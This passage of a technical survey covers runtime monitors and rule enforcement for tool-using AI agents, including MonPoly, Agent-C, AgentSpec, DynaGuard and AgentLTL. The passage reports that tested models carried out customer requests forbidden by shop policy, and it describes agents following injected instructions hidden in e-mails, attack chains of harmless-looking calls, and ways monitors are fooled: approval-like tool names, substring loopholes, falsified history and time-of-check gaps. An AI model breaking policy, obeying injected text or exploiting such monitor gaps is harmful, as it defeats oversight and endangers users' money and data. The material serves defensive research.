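| Trace 3 | 1 | refund(u2) | u1 at hour 0 | u2 | **u2** |
| Three refunds | 0 | verify(u1) | u1 at hour 0 | | |
| Three refunds | 12 | refund(u1) | u1 at hour 0 | u1 | |
| Three refunds | 48 | refund(u1) | empty | u1 | **u1** |
| Three refunds | 50 | verify(u1) | u1 at hour 50 | | |
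| Three refunds | 60 | refund(u1) | u1 at hour 50 | u1 | |

Trace 3 fails because u2 is not in the table. In the second trace, the agent makes the same call three times, and the call at hour 48 is a violation only because of the elapsed time.

The time limit also saves memory, because the monitor deletes each check from its table after a day. Without the limit, the table would have to keep every customer who had ever passed a check, and Basin and colleagues note that the memory for such a rule can grow in proportion to the whole trace.

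MonPoly rejects some formulas because their tables would be infinite. For example, `¬verify(u)` on its own is true of every possible name except that of the customer who has just passed a check. The tool accepts it only when combined with a condition that supplies a finite list of names, as `refund(u)` does here.

The 2017 paper shows how easily a rule writer can run into this problem, using the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. If the writer negates the rule and leaves the manager's name open, the monitor has to list everyone who did not approve the report, which includes every name in existence. The writer should instead describe a violation as a report that no manager approved, so that the monitor only has to name the report.

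### What the monitor found at Nokia and Google

The first large test was with Nokia, which had collected locations, calls and text messages from the phones of people taking part in a research campaign. *Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2013) uses temporal logic to express rules for how systems may use such data. The rules required that data go only to certain systems, that it be anonymised before anyone shared it, and that a request for deletion lead to deletion in all the systems concerned. Nokia's logs held roughly 260 million events and 8 gigabytes of data, judging by the developers' later statement that Google's had 100 times as many events and 50 times as much data. Because the events came from several systems, their exact order was sometimes unknown, so the group chose formulas whose verdict does not depend on that order.

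At Google, Basin, Caronni and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable Offline Monitoring*, checked more than 35,000 computers that had access to sensitive resources. They used six rules:

| Rule | Form |
|---|---|
| Entering a password or similar credentials takes at least one second | condition on a single event |
| A computer may request an access token only if it has updated successfully within the last 3 days | precedence with a time limit |
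| A remote login session ends within 24 hours | response with a deadline |
| A computer in use on the company network updates at least every 3 days | response with a deadline |
| After downloading a new configuration, a computer applies it within 30 minutes | response with a deadline |
| If a computer skips an update because it has just had one, that update took place within the last 24 hours | precedence with a time limit |

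The first rule is meant to catch scripts that log in automatically. The second and last rules have the same form as the refund rule, with a computer in place of the customer.

The logs covered two years and contained 26 billion events, or 0.4 terabytes. One computer's events never affect another's verdict under these rules, so the group could divide the log by computer into 10,000 parts and check them in parallel on 1,000 machines. Five of the rules took 2 to 2.5 hours each to check, and the one about login sessions took almost 12. The group treated all events with the same timestamp as simultaneous, so an update and a token request logged in the same second satisfy the second rule, whichever came first.

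Because the data was sensitive, Basin and colleagues did not publish the violations, but they describe two kinds. Some people accessed sensitive resources on a Monday before letting their computers update after the weekend. The monitoring also helped establish when the update process had stopped working properly on certain types of computer, which was a system fault rather than user misconduct. The study shows that rules with names and time limits can be checked on very large logs. It does not give a false-alarm rate, so it cannot be compared with the Java studies, where most alarms were false. The group clearly considered false alarms, since the rule about regular updates exempts newly installed computers.

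### Recorded runs of AI agents

MonPoly can also check events as they happen. Maris, a system from 2025, calls it while AI agents are running, but its developers tested it on only three applications with 20 artificial requests each. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used much larger collections of runs that other researchers had already recorded:

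- AgentDojo contains tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In many runs, an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail. The recordings state whether the attack succeeded.
- STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless one by one and lead to a harmful last step.
- R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, of which people labelled 301 unsafe and 270 safe.

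The main AgentDojo results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The researchers did not re-run any agent, so their figures are the share of recorded runs in which a monitor would have raised an alarm. These figures can't show what an agent would have done next if the monitor had blocked the call.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a certain class of risky action. A program assigned tool calls to the classes by looking for words in the tools' names:

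| Class of action | Examples of words in the tool's name |
|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, wipe |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
| Committing money | send_money, transfer, buy |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload |
| Operating a device or changing a configuration | execute, adjust, install |

For the first class, the rule is:

`always ∀a. (destructive(a) → once approved(a))`

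Any earlier call whose name contained a word such as "approve", "confirm" or "verify" counted as an approval, whether or not anyone had agreed to the action. For example, one STAC chain consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two produce no event, the third counts as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action, so the chain satisfies the rule. Every chain in STAC is an attack, so the monitor missed this one.

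The program also dropped the calls' arguments at this stage, so an approval of one action permitted every later risky action in the same run.

Matching on parts of words caused an odder mistake. The list of approval words originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in `invite_user_to_slack`. Inviting someone to Slack therefore counted as an approval and stopped all five rules from flagging anything for the rest of the run. The researchers corrected this error and a similar one involving tools that only read data. With both corrections, the share of successful attacks flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. They say they had settled the word lists before measuring any outcomes, so these corrections came later, but they report them openly and both are hard to object to.

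### What the five rules flagged

| Recordings | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the collection has no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

With only 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, the true share of such runs that would be flagged could plausibly lie between 22% and 38%. How tools are labelled matters about as much. When the researchers tried three other ways of assigning tools to classes, the share of attacks flagged ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

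On STAC, the unmodified MonPoly flagged the same 347 chains as the researchers' own monitor. So did DejaVu, an independently developed tool, and VeriMon, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluated the formula correctly, but not that the labels are correct, because all four monitors read the same list of labelled events. The paper describes no such comparison for AgentDojo, where the percentages appear to come from the researchers' own monitor.

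These rates are too poor for blocking calls. Suppose a company's agent completes 10,000 runs, and 100 of them contain a successful attack. At the AgentDojo rates, the rules would flag 70 of the attacks and about 2,900 of the harmless runs, so roughly one flagged run in 42 would contain a successful attack. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the rules are suitable only for choosing runs for a person to review. The alarms would still often come early enough to serve as a warning. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call.

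The weak result on R-Judge has a different cause. Many of its unsafe records involve bad advice, false information or a breach of privacy, where the harm comes from what the text means. An agent makes the same tool call whether it sends a dangerous answer or a good one, so no rule about the order of calls can distinguish the two.

### Why the order of events hardly mattered

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. In each of the 6,899 GPT-4o recordings, the user writes one message that sets the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes, so the user has no opportunity to reply to a proposed action and approve it. None of the 68 tools gives approval either.

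As a result, `once approved(a)` is false at every step of every run. The rule that a destructive action requires an earlier approval then becomes:

`always ∀a. ¬destructive(a)`

This bans destructive actions outright, and a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. The other four rules also reduce to outright bans, so the 70.1% measures how often a successful attack involves a risky type of action and is hardly a test of temporal logic.

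The results for the AgentDojo areas fit this explanation. In banking, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking assistants are meant to pay people. In travel, where the agent rarely sends money or data, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

STAC's runs contain more than one user message on average, so approvals are possible. Six chains had a tool call that looked like an approval. A strict search of the users' messages raised the number to 39, but the approval came before the harmful step in only three chains. STAC's attacks work by reaching that step without going back to the user, so better labelling could not add many approvals.

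The three collections record the order of calls but not their times, so MonPoly cannot check a limit such as "within the last day" on them. Kekatos and colleagues wrote some short logs to try such rules. One has the same times as the three-refund trace above, with consents instead of identity checks and data exports instead of refunds, and MonPoly reports the same single violation at hour 48. Another is for a rule that allows at most two operations of a device within six hours. These examples confirm that MonPoly can evaluate the rules, but they are not evidence that the rules would catch real attacks, because the researchers wrote the logs themselves.

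### Runs in which the user can say yes

Kekatos and colleagues checked whether approvals are missing from agent recordings in general by examining 1,980 runs from tau-bench, a test of customer service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agents' instructions require them to get the customer's confirmation before changing any data.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
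| Runs with an approval before the harmful step or the change of data | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

In each of the 1,039 tau-bench runs with an approval, the customer was replying to a message in which the agent had made no tool call, so the approvals were answers to proposals and not just instructions. Approvals were more frequent with GPT-4o (58.0% for the airline and 65.4% for the shop) than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.5% and 47.4%), but they were common with both models. The gap in the other two collections therefore comes from how their designers set up the conversations.

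Rules that require an approval could be meaningfully tested on tau-bench. About 89% of its runs change some data, and in roughly four out of ten of those runs the search found no approval before the change. Either the agents disobeyed their instructions or the customers agreed in words that the search did not recognise, and the study does not show which. The approvals appeared only in the customers' messages, and none of the 26 tools recorded one, so a monitor would depend on labelling free text, which introduces errors.

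Tau-bench has no attacks, so it can't replace AgentDojo. Kekatos and colleagues would like a collection that combines AgentDojo's attacks with tau-bench's conversations.

### Paying only people the account already knows

AgentDojo's banking runs contain one useful kind of history, because the agent often looks up past payments before it makes a new one. Suppose an agent reads its inbox, fetches the list of transactions and then sends money. In an ordinary run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in that list, but in an attacked run, it sends the money to an account number that appears only in an e-mail. The agent makes the same three calls in the same order in both runs.

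Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that distinguishes the two by the recipient. Their printed formula puts "always, for every payee" in front of the description of a violation, so that, read literally, it would require violations. The rule they evaluate is:

`always ∀p. (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))`

A `known_payee` event occurs when an account number appears in a sender or recipient field of earlier account data. They compared this rule with the general rule about committing money, and did the same for e-mails to people who were not in the user's directory:

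| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office work: any e-mail or other export of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office work: e-mail to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule removed five of the 11 alarms on harmless banking runs (45%) but only about 12% of the alarms on attacks, so it does distinguish the two kinds of run, although 25 harmless runs are very few. To get a larger sample, the researchers combined the recordings of all the models in AgentDojo. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none. It could never have added one, because it flags a transfer only if the general rule does too, so the p-value that the researchers call highly significant (5.3 × 10⁻²³)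 is less impressive than it looks. The size of the reduction is better evidence. In the 22 sets of runs without a defence, each from a different model, the share of harmless runs flagged fell in 20 and stayed the same in two, with a median fall of 8 percentage points.

The narrower rules also help less when all the rules are checked together. Across the four areas of AgentDojo, replacing the general money and e-mail rules with the narrower ones reduced the share of harmless runs flagged only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because many of the flagged runs still broke another rule.

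Some of the remaining alarms may be unavoidable with this kind of history, because a first payment to a new landlord and a payment to a thief both go to an account that has never appeared in the user's records. Telling them apart requires asking the user, which AgentDojo's runs don't allow.

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could also apply the payee rule, by keeping a set of account numbers and testing each transfer against it. But with MonPoly, the rule is one line with an exact meaning, and a tool that many people have already tested checks the rule. This may not be worth the trouble for a shop with a single refund rule, but it becomes more attractive with dozens of rules that combine names, roles and time limits.

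### Whether the monitor can trust the history

A rule about past events is only as reliable as the record of those events. Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker can falsify the history a monitor reads. They stopped the attack they tested by accepting a value only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made.

In the original recordings, the stricter version of the payee rule flagged the same number of successful attacks and the same number of harmless runs as the first version, so a designer who tests only on such recordings would see no reason to prefer it. The protection also depends on the lookup tool returning correct information.

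They propose three further conditions:

- A contact counts as known only if it was known before the session began.
- An approval must name the exact payee and amount.
- A payment to a new payee requires the user's explicit confirmation.

They could not test these because the recordings lack the necessary information. For the shop, the equivalent precaution is to take the `verify` event, with the customer's identifier and the result, directly from the service that checks identities, and never from text that has passed through the conversation.

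### What a recording should contain

Kekatos and colleagues end with a list of twelve fields that a recording should have for every event. The right-hand column gives an example of what each could do for the refund rules:

| Field | Use in the shop |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | decide whether the check took place within the last day |
| `actor` | distinguish the agent from the customer and the manager |
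| `tool` and `action` | identify the function called and the type of action |
| `object` and `recipient` | identify the order and the person who receives the money |
| `source` | find out where the customer's identifier came from |
| `approval_id` | connect a large refund with the approval that covers it |
| `session_id` | reject a check from an earlier session |
| `state_before` and `state_after` | confirm that the refund changed the account |
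| `trust_domain` | separate the shop's own records from text supplied by others |

The existing collections record the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and the recipient. They don't record clock times, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains. Adding these should take little work, because the software that runs an agent's tools has this information at the time of each call. But `approval_id` will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything, so test designers also have to let the user respond to approval requests.

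The list has no separate field for the result a tool returned or for an amount of money, even though one of the proposed conditions requires an approval to name the exact amount. The shop would need both fields, because a manager who approved €600 has not approved €6,000, and an identity check that found no match should not permit a refund.

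## Agent-C: blocking an AI agent's tool call until the required check has happened

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested live agents to see what they do after a monitor refuses one of their calls, which recorded runs can't show. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call before it takes effect. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model try again. They report that agents using Agent-C never broke a rule and usually completed more of their tasks.

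The tests use the tau-bench conversations with customers of an online shop and an airline. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify each customer, by e-mail address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In one task, a customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a camera and gives her order number. An agent guarded by a rival system, DynaGuard, immediately fetches the order and tells her what is in it. The order is hers, but the agent has not checked her identity, so a stranger with the number might have got the same answer.

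### The order-details rule

In Agent-C's rule language, slightly shortened, the rule that would have stopped this is:

```
before(
    get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
    f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
    output(f) != "Error: user not found"
      && state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the call the rule restricts, and `True` means it applies to every such call. The next line names the call that must have come earlier, and the last two lines set conditions on that earlier call. `output(f)` is what the earlier lookup returned, which is the customer's identifier if the lookup succeeded. `state(...)` reads the shop's database, here to find who owns the order.

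This is a precedence rule in which only a successful check on the right customer counts. The database condition is useful because the trace may not contain the order's owner. MonPoly could apply the same rule only if the log recorded the owner as an event. With Agent-C, tool developers write small read-only functions that get such facts from the database.

The language also has `after`, for response rules, and other forms for requiring or forbidding particular calls and sequences. Rule writers can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". A rule can refer to the outputs of earlier calls but not to the output of the proposed call, which doesn't exist yet.

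### How the solver decides

Agent-C translates the rule into a formula with explicit step numbers, similar to Pnueli's formulas with time variables:

```
for every step t:
    if tool(t) = get_order_details
    then there is a step s < t such that
        tool(s) = find_user_id_by_email
        and output(s) ≠ "Error: user not found"
        and owner(t) = output(s)
```

A second formula describes the trace so far plus the proposed call, and leaves all later steps open. Agent-C passes both formulas to the solver Z3, which searches for later steps that make both formulas true. If Z3 finds a solution, at least one continuation obeys the rule, and Agent-C allows the call. If there is no solution, the call would break the rule whatever steps followed.

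Suppose order W1 belongs to u1 and order W2 belongs to u2. The agent proposes four calls in turn:

| Proposed call | Customers identified so far | Owner of the order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_order_details(W1) | none | u1 | refuse |
| find_user_id_by_email(u1's address) | none | | allow |
| get_order_details(W2) | u1 | u2 | refuse |
| get_order_details(W1) | u1 | u1 | allow |

For a single precedence rule, a table of identified customers would give the same verdicts with less computation. A solver is more useful when rules interact. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids closing a particular file. If a separate monitor checked each rule, both would let the agent open that file. Z3 would find that no continuation satisfies both rules, so Agent-C would refuse the call to open the file.

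Like the gates that Ray studied, Agent-C can't guarantee that an agent follows a response rule. If the model tries to finish before a required event has happened, Agent-C ends the run with an error but does not make the event happen. The team's proof that complete runs comply does not cover runs that end this way.

Z3 may also fail to reach an answer within the two-minute limit. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so a slow check can leave the customer's task unfinished but can't let a forbidden call through.

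### Producing a different call

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one from a list of probabilities. With an open model, whose files anyone can download, Agent-C can read these probabilities and intervene while the model is writing:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and the model writes it again.
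3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the necessary facts from the database and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds no solution, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name, makes the same violation less likely, and lets the model try again.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's input, and the run continues.

The solver therefore checks complete calls even when Agent-C intervenes during writing. Intervening at that stage avoids having to start again from the beginning.

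Companies that sell access to closed models don't release the full list of probabilities. For these models, Agent-C waits for a complete response, checks the call in it, and resends the whole prompt if the call is forbidden. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, where a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so resending probably changed little until the prompt included the error message. If so, Agent-C worked for this model much like an ordinary gate that refuses a call and gives a reason.

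On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both versions complied in every run, but the version that resamples whole calls completed fewer tasks (36.52% against 42.11% in the shop tests, and 36.73% against 39.27% in the airline tests). In the airline tests, it also used about two-thirds more input tokens and more than twice as many output tokens.

One shop conversation shows how a refusal can help. A customer gave an order number and asked to exchange two kettles. Qwen3-8B immediately tried to fetch the order, but Agent-C blocked the call. In the next round, the model looked the customer up by name and postcode, then completed the exchange.

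### Results with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Tau-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. The team ran each task three times. Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. With Agent-C it was 100% for both models in both settings, so the table gives only the figures without it:

| Model and setting | Conformance without Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
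|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.04% | 76.52% | 80.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.00% | 42.00% | 43.54% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.88% | 71.01% | 73.62% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.33% | 38.00% | 42.84% |

The paper's abstract combines the settings. In the December 2025 version, Kamath and colleagues report that conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same conformance figures but lower task success, rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Averaging the table's figures over the 165 tasks gives the ICLR numbers, so these are probably the ones to use. In both versions, task success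 rises by between three and five percentage points.

The combined conformance figures are much lower than the shop figures in the table partly because they include 34 hostile tasks, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue that refund, although its instructions forbade it. It followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 hostile shop tasks and carried out the harmful request in 5. On the same tasks, GPT-5 followed the policy in about 71% of its runs and carried out the harmful request in about 4%. The project page, *Agent-C* (2025), presents the combined conformance figures as results for ordinary shop tasks, which the paper's tables contradict.

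The gain in task success is also hard to interpret, because a run counts as a success only if the agent completed the task and broke no rule. If an unguarded agent did what the customer wanted but skipped a check, the run counts as a failure. Some of the gain may come from such runs becoming compliant, and Kamath and colleagues do not say how much.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Both companies have since released several stronger models, so the rates at which unguarded agents break the rules may be out of date.

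### AgentSpec and DynaGuard

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guards on three open Qwen3 models from 2025. Average conformance was 37.79% with no guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules with three parts: a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response if they hold. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user, so a transfer to the user's son Bob goes through but one to a colleague called Bob waits for approval. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider. The language has no operator for "earlier in the run", so a rule writer who needs to check earlier events has to program that check into a condition.

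*DynaGuard* (2025) presents a language model trained to judge text against rules that the user writes in plain English. Nobody has to formalise the policy, but the judge can make mistakes in either direction. These are the results for the largest of the three Qwen3 models:

| Guard | Shop: conformance | Shop: task success | Airline: conformance | Airline: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69% | 25.52% | 35.33% | 17.33% |
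| DynaGuard | 77.10% | 9.57% | 69.39% | 17.01% |
| AgentSpec | 84.06% | 37.39% | 79.33% | 38.67% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% | 100% | 35.83% |

In the shop, the agent completed fewer tasks with DynaGuard than with no guard at all. In the kettle conversation, DynaGuard rejected many calls but still let the agent fetch the order before identifying the customer. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested five guard models that accept custom policies and ten leading general models, and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depends on another.

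AgentSpec applies its rules mechanically, so its failures need a different explanation. In one hostile task, the agent correctly identified a customer called Sophia Hernandez and then tried to fetch someone else's order, and AgentSpec did not stop it. AgentSpec lets users write their own conditions, and one that looked up the order's owner might have caught this. The comparison therefore depends partly on how Kamath and colleagues translated the policy for AgentSpec. In the airline tests, AgentSpec's task success was slightly higher than Agent-C's.

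Agent-C was slower than AgentSpec. With the largest model, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 with no guard.

### Why the score is exactly 100%

Kamath and colleagues describe the results as "perfect safety". They measured conformance by analysing each trace after the run, but they do not describe a second set of rules or a human review. If the analysis used the same rules that Agent-C enforced, only a bug in the software could have produced a score below 100%, because the team proves that Agent-C allows a call only if the trace still complies with the rules afterwards. All 20 combinations of model, setting and type of task scored 100.00% with no variation between trials, which fits this explanation.

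The 0% harm figure adds little, because the paper's table of measures counts a run as harmful only if the agent broke the policy and completed the harmful request, so a run that complies can't count as harmful. The team also wrote a list of harmful calls by hand for each hostile task, which could serve as an independent test if applied to every run, including those that broke no rule.

Task success is better evidence, because tau-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task. A guard that reached 100% conformance by refusing every call would score poorly on that test. Agent-C's scores show that agents can still do much of their work under these rules.

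Other researchers also use one set of rules for both purposes. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does so by design, and *LEANGUARD* (2026) measures compliance by its own verdicts but reports it separately from task completion. A more independent test would judge the outcome. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, checks the final contents of the database and includes tasks in which the agent should refuse. If a guard lacked a rule and the agent made a forbidden change, that change would appear in the database.

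### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the formal rules, which may differ from the policy. For example, the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts any payment method that matches the original or has `gift_card` in its identifier. It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation. The refund tool might make these checks itself, but none of the hostile tasks involves a card that would fail them, so the tests could not reveal the gap.

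The policy can also be weak. A thief who knows Sofia Li's name and postcode passes the identity check, and the agent can then help the thief without breaking any rule. The hostile tasks include customers who give no details or false ones, but none who gives another person's correct details.

Another gap is that nothing checks the agent's record of a customer's approval against what the customer wrote. Tau-bench's tools don't record approval of a change, so the team added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record it. If the agent mistakes "let me think about it" for a yes, it can record an approval and cancel the order, and the run counts as compliant. A shop could avoid this by having its own software record a click on a confirmation button. *LEANGUARD* takes a similar precaution in a second set of tests. The application, rather than the agent, must authorise every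 effect of a tool call, and each sensitive change needs a new confirmation that works only once.

Agent-C also cannot control what happens outside the tools it checks. For example, the shop's policy forbids the agent from inventing information, but an agent can promise a refund in a message without calling any tool.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the database while Agent-C is working. Suppose the rule allows the agent to cancel an order only if it is still pending. Agent-C reads the status, finds "pending" and starts the solver, which alone can take up to two minutes. If the warehouse ships the parcel before the cancellation goes through, Agent-C has approved the call based on an outdated status.

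Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 tasks to study it in AI agents. Rewriting the prompt, watching for changes in the data, and fusing the check and the action into one tool together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same fault in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. A shop with an ordinary database can prevent the fault more reliably by checking the status and canceling the order in a single transaction, so that no other change can come in between.

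### Letting a language model write the rules

Most shops have a written policy but nobody who can turn it into logic, so Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and completed 42.11% of the ordinary shop tasks, the same as with the team's own rules.

For comparison, the paper prints the team's rule and the model's rule for one tool, which reads a customer's profile. The team's rule requires an earlier lookup that returned the same customer. The model's rule, as printed, requires only that some lookup by e-mail succeeded, so an agent could identify one customer and then read another's profile. The test was unlikely to expose this because ordinary tau-bench customers ask about their own accounts. The paper reports no test of the model's rules on the hostile tasks.

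The model's version also begins with six extra rules, each requiring the agent to read the profile before using a certain tool, such as the one that cancels orders. The rules are joined by "or", so the agent has to satisfy only one of them. A `before` rule is satisfied if the agent never uses the restricted tool, so the agent can break this part only by using all six tools without reading the profile first. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct and say that the rules for other tools already cover the extra checks.

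*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) suggests where such translation is difficult. It presents VLTL-Bench, a collection of thousands of sentences with their correct formulas, which tests the parts of the task separately. Existing translation tools were good at finding the phrases that name events and at getting the logical structure right, but they struggled with grounding, which means matching each phrase to a condition in a particular system. For example, a tool has to recognise that "drop off the long chair" means `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`. The sentences come from templates and can be rather unnatural, so a real policy might cause other problems.

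In the shop, the rule's logical structure is that one call must come before another. Grounding the rule means knowing that `find_user_id_by_email` is the call that identifies a customer, and that `order_belongs_to` gives the owner of an order. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude much of this information in the prompt, including descriptions of the tools, a list of the database checks and a complete example rule with an explanation. Their result is therefore weaker evidence for a shop that has only its policy document.

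Language models can also leave out cases. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write AgentSpec rules for agents that control robots. The rules had a precision of 95.56%, meaning nearly everything they flagged was a real hazard, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Models may still cover more of a long policy than people do. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to write rules and a separate step to criticise them. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than rules earlier researchers had coded by hand. However, a rule can misstate the sentence it covers. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that models can produce plausible but incorrect rules, and that a compact rule language may fail to capture constraints on time.

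A formal proof doesn't remove this risk. In *interwhen* (2026), a model turns a policy into a specification, then writes a checking program with a proof that the program is consistent with the specification. If the specification omits the condition that both calls concern the same customer, the proof still succeeds.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a check on that first step. A translator that sees only the formal rule describes it in ordinary language, and the system compares the description with the original policy. For Claude's profile rule, an accurate description would be "before reading any customer's profile, the agent must have found some customer by e-mail". A reader who knows the policy would notice that "some customer" need not be the one whose profile is read. *LEANGUARD* relies on such readers to review and correct its rules for τ²-bench, which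 a model drafted. The result was 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines, short enough for a person to read in full.

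## AgentLTL: scoring, warning and training agents with the same rules

Agent-C either allows a tool call or blocks it. A developer may also want to measure how closely a model follows a set of rules, or train the model to follow them better. Elkoussy and Perez built AgentLTL to do all of this with one set of rules.

Their opening example is an agent that answers questions about a program's source code. In one run, it searches the code, reads a file and then answers. In another, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. A test that marks only the answer gives both runs full marks, but an agent that relies on what the model remembers from its training will be wrong once the code has changed. Three rules tell the runs apart:

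- A search must come before the answer.
- The agent must read a file.
- Every file or function named in the answer must appear in something that a tool returned.

The first run satisfies all three rules, and the second breaks them all.

### Rules for a hotel

AgentLTL borrows its approach from software for managing business processes. *DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, 2007) describes a system that lets staff do anything that no rule forbids. Older systems prescribed every step in order, so they treated any departure from the plan as an exception. In the paper's hotel example, reception must register a guest's details first, and every use of room service must lead to a bill. The hotel must also charge any guest who checks out, but it may do so before or after checkout. To add a rule, a manager picks a template from a list and draws a line between two activities, without having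 to read the underlying LTL formula.

DECLARE's precedence template is the same formula as the plain refund rule, `¬refund W verify`. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) also lists an "alternate precedence" template, which is the same as the fresh-check rule.

DECLARE also lets a manager make a rule optional. The hotel doesn't normally charge for extra cleaning, but it may if the guest caused the mess. If a receptionist is about to close the case without billing for the cleaning, the system shows a warning, a seriousness level from 1 to 10 and some advice. The receptionist can close the case anyway. One of AgentLTL's settings gives a language model the same choice.

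### When the run is over

An agent's run eventually ends. Alpern and Schneider handled finished runs by repeating the last state forever, whereas DECLARE and AgentLTL evaluate formulas on a trace that stops. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that this changes what some formulas mean.

"Eventually p" now means that p is true at some point up to and including the last event, so the rule that every refund is eventually recorded can be judged true or false when the run ends. Other formulas lose their usual meaning. On an endless run, `always eventually record` requires records to keep coming, but on a finished trace it only requires the last event to be a record, because no later event could satisfy `eventually record` at that step.

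AgentLTL counts `next p` as false at the last event because no step follows. The fresh-check formula would therefore reject the harmless trace verify(u1), refund(u1), because it requires a condition to hold at the step after the refund. A rule writer can avoid this with `¬next ¬p`, which is true when there is no next step. DECLARE's alternate precedence uses this weaker form of "next".

AgentLTL's ready-made conditions can also mislead. `Before(verify, refund)` compares the first verify with the first refund and is false if either is missing, so it rejects trace 4, in which the system checks a customer and pays nothing. `Called(verify)` is true if a verify occurs anywhere in the trace, so the weak-until formula would accept trace 2 if it used this condition, even though the check comes after the payment. The formula works only with conditions that refer to the current step, which users can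 define in AgentLTL.

### A score between 0 and 1

Each rule in AgentLTL has a weight, and the compliance score of a finished run is:

`score = 1 − (total weight of broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)`

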